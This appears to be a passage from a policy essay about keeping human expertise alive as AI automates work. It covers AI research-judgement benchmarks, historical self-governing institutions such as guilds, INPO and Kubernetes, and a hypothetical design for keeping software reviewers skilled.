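People still seem to have an advantage in some kinds of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose between proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

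In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time (margin of error about 10 points), compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree 77 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The test measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows which proposals would have produced useful results. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. The experts agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before the discussions and the selection of confident answers. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the experts had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the models had also done too little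 work to give a considered opinion.

Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how well each proposal answered it. Future models could close the gap, as Baig and colleagues expect.

### Four needs that a skill can serve

An employer might need a human skill for routine checking, emergencies, deciding what work is worth doing, or training successors. Evidence that people are no longer needed for one of these purposes may not apply to the others.

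For routine checking, the best evidence would be a trial in ordinary work that compared AI alone with people and AI together. The trial should include unfamiliar cases, since a system may fail on patients or problems unlike those its developers tested. It would also need many cases to rule out rare mistakes. If an AI system makes no serious mistake in 3,000 cases, an employer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases without one.

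Testing whether an AI is reliable also requires knowing the right answers. In some fields, later events can supply them, as when the Swedish mammography trial counted cancers that appeared between screenings. In others, only experts can supply them, so an employer should collect the evidence before letting those experts go. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Employers may stop checking such work because of the cost, not because the AI is reliable. An employer can restore routine checking fairly easily while people who used to do it are still available.

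Good average results don't by themselves justify giving up an emergency backup. Lovett compares a reserve of experts to insurance, whose value becomes clear only when somebody needs it. At the conference where Chehade spoke, Duke Health executive Eric Poon said of doctors, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". A hospital could stop maintaining the skill if it had an independent second system, or if drills and records of past outages showed that patients could safely wait. It could rebuild the skill between emergencies, but training takes too long to help during one, which is one reason to set a minimum standard for rare failures.

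Judgments about goals and significance are harder to test. Researchers could follow up funded projects to see whether AI predicted the successful ones better than experts did. If it did, funders would have good reason to rely on it for such predictions. But no test of accuracy can show whether a patient should accept more treatment for a slightly longer life, or which problems researchers in a field should care about.

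The philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín argues in *When Medical AI Works Well* (2026) that accurate AI can change what doctors and patients value. Once a system predicts a disease, a healthy person may feel irresponsible for refusing further tests. A doctor who rejects the system's advice may have to explain why, while one who follows it does not. A hospital could still formally return such decisions to its doctors, but by then the doctors may have adopted the system's priorities without noticing.

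Training successors matters only while one of the other needs remains. However, doing a task that AI has taken over may still be how beginners learn a harder one that people have to do. To find out, a profession could let some beginners skip the automated task and, years later, compare both groups' unaided performance on the harder work.

A decision to stop training successors is the hardest to reverse. Once the last people with a skill retire, anyone who wants to revive it has to learn from books, recordings and trial and error. Keeping a few teachers in practice would cost far less than keeping a whole profession skilled, and the profession could still resume training later.

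A forecast that AI will replace experts is a poor reason to stop training them. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon displace radiologists. Theo Zanos of Northwell Health said at the conference that the shortage of radiologists is now worse than ever. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists because of Hinton's forecast, the shortage would be even worse.

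The people who decide whether the expertise is still needed also have their own interests. Senior practitioners benefit, as guild masters did, if everyone believes their skills are indispensable, while employers save money if they can do without those skills.

### Different answers within one profession

AI can outperform experts at one part of a job and do poorly at another. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 24 human experts and a set of AI models designed experiments on eight research problems in AI development, and a separate AI system ran the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the results of the best human attempts with less than half the computing time and at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt, though its advantage in computing time could have been as small as 15 percent.

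These problems had clear scores and quick feedback, so a model could try an approach, measure the result and adjust. Someone choosing between safety proposals gets no such feedback. A laboratory might therefore reasonably leave the design of many experiments to AI while still training people to choose the problems.

But in *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI agents had less trouble finding the directions that researchers pursued than turning them into concrete approaches. The paper compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The agents wrote their proposals without running any experiments, and this lack of feedback may explain why they did worse at methods than the models in *TasteVal*.

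Expertise may still be needed for some parts of a task but not others. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, discusses a test in which eight language models extracted data from thousands of published studies. Together they took less than an hour to do work that would have taken a person an estimated 6,500 hours or more. Their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable. Researchers could stop checking the variables that the models reliably get right, but to identify those variables they would need people who can extract the data correctly.

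A rule requiring unaided practice in every part of a job would waste time on tasks nobody needs to do by hand, and employers would have good reason to resist it. The reactor rules avoid some of this waste by listing the tasks and faults operators must practise. A profession could keep a similar list and remove a task once tests showed that people no longer needed to do it for any of the four purposes.

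## What the cases share and where they differ

Once a profession has worked out which skills people still need, it must get somebody to pay for maintaining those skills. Guilds, regulators, trade associations and conferences have done this in different ways. The table compares them with the Spanish irrigation districts that Ostrom studied.

| Case | What is shared | Who uses it | Who makes the rules | What is monitored | Sanctions | Evidence |
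|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish irrigation districts | Canal water | Farmers | Farmers | Who takes water, and when | Mostly small fines | Centuries of use with little recorded theft |
| Craft guilds | A trade's skill and good name | Masters and customers | Masters, under town privileges | Goods, workshops, who does the work | Fines, boycotts, expulsion | Long-lasting; effect on skill disputed |
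| German chambers | Trained workers | Employers | Parliament; the chambers apply the rules | Firms' fitness to train, trainees' final examination | Loss of the right to train | Firms still train; the chambers' own effect is unclear |
| US airline pilots | Pilots' skill | Airlines and passengers | FAA | Landings in the past 90 days | No flying until supervised landings | Recent practice helps; effect of the rule unknown |
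| US reactor operators | Operators' skill | Power companies and the public | NRC | Shifts, drills, test results | No duty until supervised shifts or retraining | Effect of the rules unknown |
| INPO | Nuclear power's reputation | Power companies | Member companies | How people run each plant | Peer pressure, insurance costs, suspension | Large improvement, but no comparison group |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | The chemical industry's reputation | Chemical companies | Trade association | Companies' own reports | Expulsion, never used | No sign that members improved faster |
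| British medical licensing | Doctors' competence | Patients and hospitals | GMC, under Parliament | Appraisals and feedback | From a warning to loss of licence | More regular appraisal; effect on patients unknown |
| American specialty boards | Doctors' competence | Patients, hospitals, insurers | The boards | Mainly knowledge | A warning, then loss of the certificate | Scores predict patients' outcomes; requiring recertification changed little |
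| English breast screening | Readers' skill | Women who attend screening | Screening programme | Number of readings, test results, missed cancers | Mainly feedback and review | Tests may flatter readers |
| Machine-learning conferences | Reviewers' time | Authors | Organizers | Reviews, banned use of AI | Rejection of the offender's papers | More reviewers, but most banned AI use went undetected |

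### Ostrom's principles across the cases

1. **Clear boundaries.** Guilds, chambers, licensing bodies and INPO know who their members are. Peer review has a weaker boundary, since almost any researcher may submit a paper.
2. **Rules that fit local conditions and match contributions to benefits.** Each nuclear plant can adapt its training to its own equipment. INPO bases a member's dues on how many sites and reactors it has, according to the institute's account in the NRC's national report. ICLR, by contrast, asks an author of 20 papers for no more reviews than an author of three.
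3. **A say in the rules.** Guild masters had one, and so do INPO's members. Pilots and British doctors have much less, and American doctors had to revolt to get their boards to listen.
4. **Monitors who answer to the users.** INPO comes closest. Responsible Care had no outside monitors in the 1990s, and guild officers visited workshops rarely.
5. **Graduated sanctions.** INPO and the medical regulators start with warnings. ICML could reject a paper over one flagged review. Shared AI resources and open-source software are weak here too, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) found in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, because these communities can do little to free-riders short of excluding them.
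6. **Cheap conflict resolution.** None of the later cases has anything quite like Valencia's Thursday court, though ICLR let authors appeal when its software flagged their references.
7. **Recognition by government.** INPO has a written agreement with the NRC. Towns could withdraw a guild's privileges, and several American states have restricted the use of recertification.
8. **Nesting.** INPO belongs to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) and runs one of its four regional centres. No organization above the conferences manages the pool of reviewers.

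Guilds fit most of these principles and lasted for centuries, but historians still dispute whether they trained people well. So the features that help an institution survive may not preserve the skill that outsiders depend on.

### Self-rule without an enforcer

INPO took time to establish itself, even with the backing of a regulator and an insurer. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged it during its first five years, and it gained more authority only after senior executives reviewed it. In 2010 a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

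Responsible Care had no enforcer, and its members' plants did not reduce their pollution, relative to their size, any more than comparable plants did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, a study of 2,735 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 that allowed for firms choosing whether to join. The firms that joined also seem to have been those that found pollution harder to cut. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists such adverse selection and free-riding among the obstacles to self-regulation.

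Some groups govern themselves without much outside help. Japanese villagers patrolled their own forests, though they lived side by side and depended on the same land. A modern example is Kubernetes, a free program that companies use to run software across many computers. Its contributors work for different employers, and no regulator decides who may review its code.

An older version of Kubernetes' *Community membership* rules required each new member to have two sponsors from different companies. To become a reviewer, a person had to have been a member for three months, been the main reviewer on at least 5 code changes, and reviewed or merged at least 20 substantial changes. Anyone who contributed nothing for 18 months lost their membership and had to catch up and reapply to regain it.

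The project has since tightened this rule, announcing a cut in the period from 18 months to 12 (Saggu, 2023, *Updates to Kubernetes Org Membership Requirements*). In January 2024, 751 of 2,042 members faced removal (Kubernetes, 2024). In June 2025, 300 of 1,532 did (Saggu, 2025, *2025 Kubernetes GitHub Org Membership Audit & Cleanup*). The share may have fallen simply because the earlier round cleared a backlog.

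Kubernetes can enforce its rules because it controls who may approve changes to its code, just as a conference controls which papers it accepts. Self-rule therefore seems to require control over something members want, though this need not be a state licence. A company writing private software for its own use needs no such approval from its peers.

### Hours or skill

Most of these bodies count activity. The FAA counts landings, nursing regulators count hours, and the Kubernetes project counts contributions. Such records are easy to collect and hard to dispute, but a person can meet the minimum while getting worse at the job.

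Reactor operators must work enough shifts and pass tests, and English breast screening also combines regular practice with testing. German chambers test skill, but only at the end of training. American specialty boards keep testing doctors, though mainly on knowledge.

Testing skill is not always enough, as the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom showed, and people still need regular practice between tests.

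### Who pays and who benefits

Upkeep is easiest to sustain when the people who contribute to it also benefit, as irrigators, INPO's members and German firms with trainees do. Contributors and beneficiaries overlap less in medicine and peer review, where the time doctors and reviewers give mostly benefits others.

Airlines are a counterexample, because the law makes them pay for simulator sessions whether or not the landing rule benefits them. Guild masters did benefit from the rules they paid to enforce, but partly by keeping competitors out.

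### Whether practitioners can bind employers

Guild masters and INPO's members could make rules for employers because they were employers themselves. A medical regulator usually has no say in how many junior radiologists a hospital hires or how much of their work it gives to AI.

Practitioners' rules can affect employers indirectly. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that the community behind the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, moved in 2026 to require a tag on AI-assisted changes. A company that wants its code in Linux has to follow this rule, which it could not have written alone. But the rule does not cover the company's private code or require it to train anyone.

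None of the cases is a clear example of practitioners, acting without employers or the state, making companies keep junior jobs that automation had made unprofitable.

### Lovett's suggestions

Lovett proposes measures at three levels and presents them as hypotheses to test.

Firms could let beginners learn a task before giving them AI, set minimum periods of independent work and provide places to practise without AI. They could also choose systems that make people reason before they see an answer. In one experiment, people judged arguments more accurately when an AI system phrased its explanations as questions. The experiment measured this only within one session, so it does not show that people became better at judging arguments without AI.

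Professional associations could each try different rules and copy those that work. One option is a voluntary credential with two tiers, one for people who have shown they can do the work without AI and another for people who are competent with it. Associations could also make periodic assessment without AI part of continuing education.

Governments could offer subsidies, tax credits or matching funds to firms that keep training people, and grants to associations that experiment. Lovett prefers this to new prohibitions, although he thinks regulators of safety-critical work could extend their existing rules.

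A voluntary credential may attract few people. Texas became the first American state to license software engineers in 1998, according to NSPE (2018), a society of professional engineers, and a national examination followed in 2013. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings, and NCEES, which ran it, ended it after April 2019. IEEE-USA InSight attributes the low turnout partly to a general engineering examination that candidates had to pass first, because many good programmers had the wrong background for it.

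Lovett's credential would probably need support from employers or clients, like the support American specialty certificates get from hospitals and insurers. Otherwise, the people most likely to take an unaided test would be those already confident of passing.

### Obstacles in software and finance

Most programmers need no licence, so nobody can suspend one for lack of practice. In finance, many countries license people who sell investments, but an analyst who values companies for a fund often needs no licence. Lovett thinks associations in technology and financial analysis are also less able to enforce standards than those in medicine or law.

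Inspection gets harder as the number of firms grows. INPO has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million for 22 members, and in 2025 it expected to borrow 650 more people for short assignments. Even at a tenth of INPO's staffing per member, an inspectorate for 1,000 software companies would need about 1,700 people.

A software company can also send its code to reviewers in another country, whereas a utility cannot move a reactor abroad to avoid inspection. International inspection is possible, since plants from Canada to China take part in WANO, but INPO reports that American export controls have reduced how much it can share.

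Reactor operators can practise the same list of tasks for years, but a test for programmers may need new material every few months because their tasks change quickly. Garrido-Merchán points out that published tests of AI lose their value once developers train models on the answers. Published tests for people can lose their value in the same way, since people can learn the answers too.

The delay before a shortage of experts appears may be the most serious obstacle. Lovett expects a decline in the number of experts to become measurable only over 10 to 20 years. A farmer notices missing water the same day, but an executive who closes a trainee scheme may retire before the shortage appears. Testing how many errors people catch could give an earlier warning than counting experts. Past automation may also be a poor guide. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that cash machines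 and office software left other ways into an occupation, whereas AI often takes over the entry-level work.

### Nested institutions or government action

Ostrom replied to the problem of scale by arguing that large systems can consist of small ones. For example, a software team could record who has practised, and its company could run the tests. An association could exchange inspectors, and a government could require good results for critical systems.

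*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the oversight of AI among people who correct individual outputs, people who look for patterns across many cases, and compliance officers who enforce legal duties. The European Union's AI Act already requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people. The Act does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work, as Gan and Gan point out, but an association could write a standard for this.

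Nesting makes it easier to coordinate many groups, but it gives none of them power over a company that refuses to join. That is the main argument for acting through government instead.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues for a tax on automation. It is about firms that lay off one another's customers, but the same reasoning applies to lost expertise. If ten equal firms hire from the same pool of experts, a firm that stops training bears only about a tenth of the damage. A tax equal to the other nine tenths would make it consider all of the damage. The government would have to find out how much each firm had automated, which is difficult, though records of AI purchases may help.

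The alternatives to a tax have drawbacks as well:

- Subsidies are easier for firms to accept, but they can pay for training that would have happened anyway. Much of England's apprenticeship levy went to existing staff.
- Liability works when a victim can trace the harm to one firm. Nobody could trace a shortage of experts in 2040 to a particular company's hiring decisions in 2026.
- Direct regulation covers every firm, but the regulator needs experts from the same pool to write the tests and judge the results.

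Governments can more easily make every firm contribute, and practitioners probably know more about which skills matter and how their colleagues might cheat. INPO and the NRC divide the work roughly this way, although nuclear power has unusually few firms.

### A hypothetical design for software review

Suppose 40 companies that write software for hospitals employ 2,000 people to review code. The companies form an association, and the hospitals agree to buy only from its members.

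| Part | Rule | Where the idea comes from | How a firm could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Companies register their reviewers, each of whom needs 20 substantial reviews and sponsors from two companies | Kubernetes | Send the work to a contractor outside the association |
| Practice | Ten substantial reviews without AI every quarter | Reactor operators' shifts, pilots' landings | Pick easy changes or secretly use AI |
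| Test | A yearly test without AI, using planted errors | Airport screening, English breast screening | Coach reviewers on old errors or send only the best ones |
| Inspection | A visit every two years by permanent inspectors and staff from other members | INPO | Tidy up beforehand, or agree with other members to go easy on each other |
| Sanctions | A private warning, then a deadline, a report to all the chief executives, higher dues and finally suspension | INPO, Ostrom's irrigators | Leave the association and find other customers |
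| Return | Ten reviews alongside a registered colleague after a lapse | Reactor operators' supervised shifts | Get a friend to sign without watching |
| Levy | $15,000 for each trainee place left empty, paid to members that train | German construction industry | Relabel experienced staff as trainees |

If each unaided review takes two hours, the minimum is 80 hours a year, or about 5 percent of a full-time job. The company needs much of this work done anyway. Inspectors could make cheating harder by choosing at random which changes people review unaided and who takes the test.

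The test might give each reviewer 20 code changes, 5 with planted errors and 15 without. Suppose reviewers typically catch half of the errors and wrongly flag 5 percent of the sound changes, a d' of 1.645. One person's score would have a standard error of about 0.8 by the approximation Gan and Gan use, so a competent reviewer could easily look incompetent. The combined score of 20 equally skilled reviewers would have a standard error of about 0.17. The association should therefore judge companies on their combined results and use an individual's score only as a reason to offer more practice.

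The test would also need careful scoring. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) tested AI reviewers on wrong code changes that looked right. At one setting, a model accepted 28 wrong changes, though it had named the defect in 16 of them. People may do the same, so the test should record both what they notice and what they decide. The AI reviewers also rejected supposedly correct changes 27 times, and in 24 of those cases they had identified a real defect, so whoever sets the test must check that the changes meant to be correct have no defects.

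Twenty inspections a year, each taking ten people two weeks, would need about nine full-time staff. Companies with 2,000 reviewers could spare that many, but competitors may not want to show each other their code. The association could choose inspectors from companies that make different products and bind them to secrecy, much as INPO keeps its reports confidential.

Each company would owe one new trainee a year for every 20 reviewers, or 100 across the association. If they all qualified, they could replace departing reviewers as long as no more than 5 percent left each year. In the earlier poaching example, where a firm lost $10,000 on each trainee, a $15,000 levy would make training the cheaper choice. Inspectors would still need to check that trainees were reviewing code themselves.

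The arrangement depends on the hospitals continuing to buy from the association's members. If they began to buy cheaper software from an outside company, the members would keep paying for training while their new competitor hired the people they had trained.
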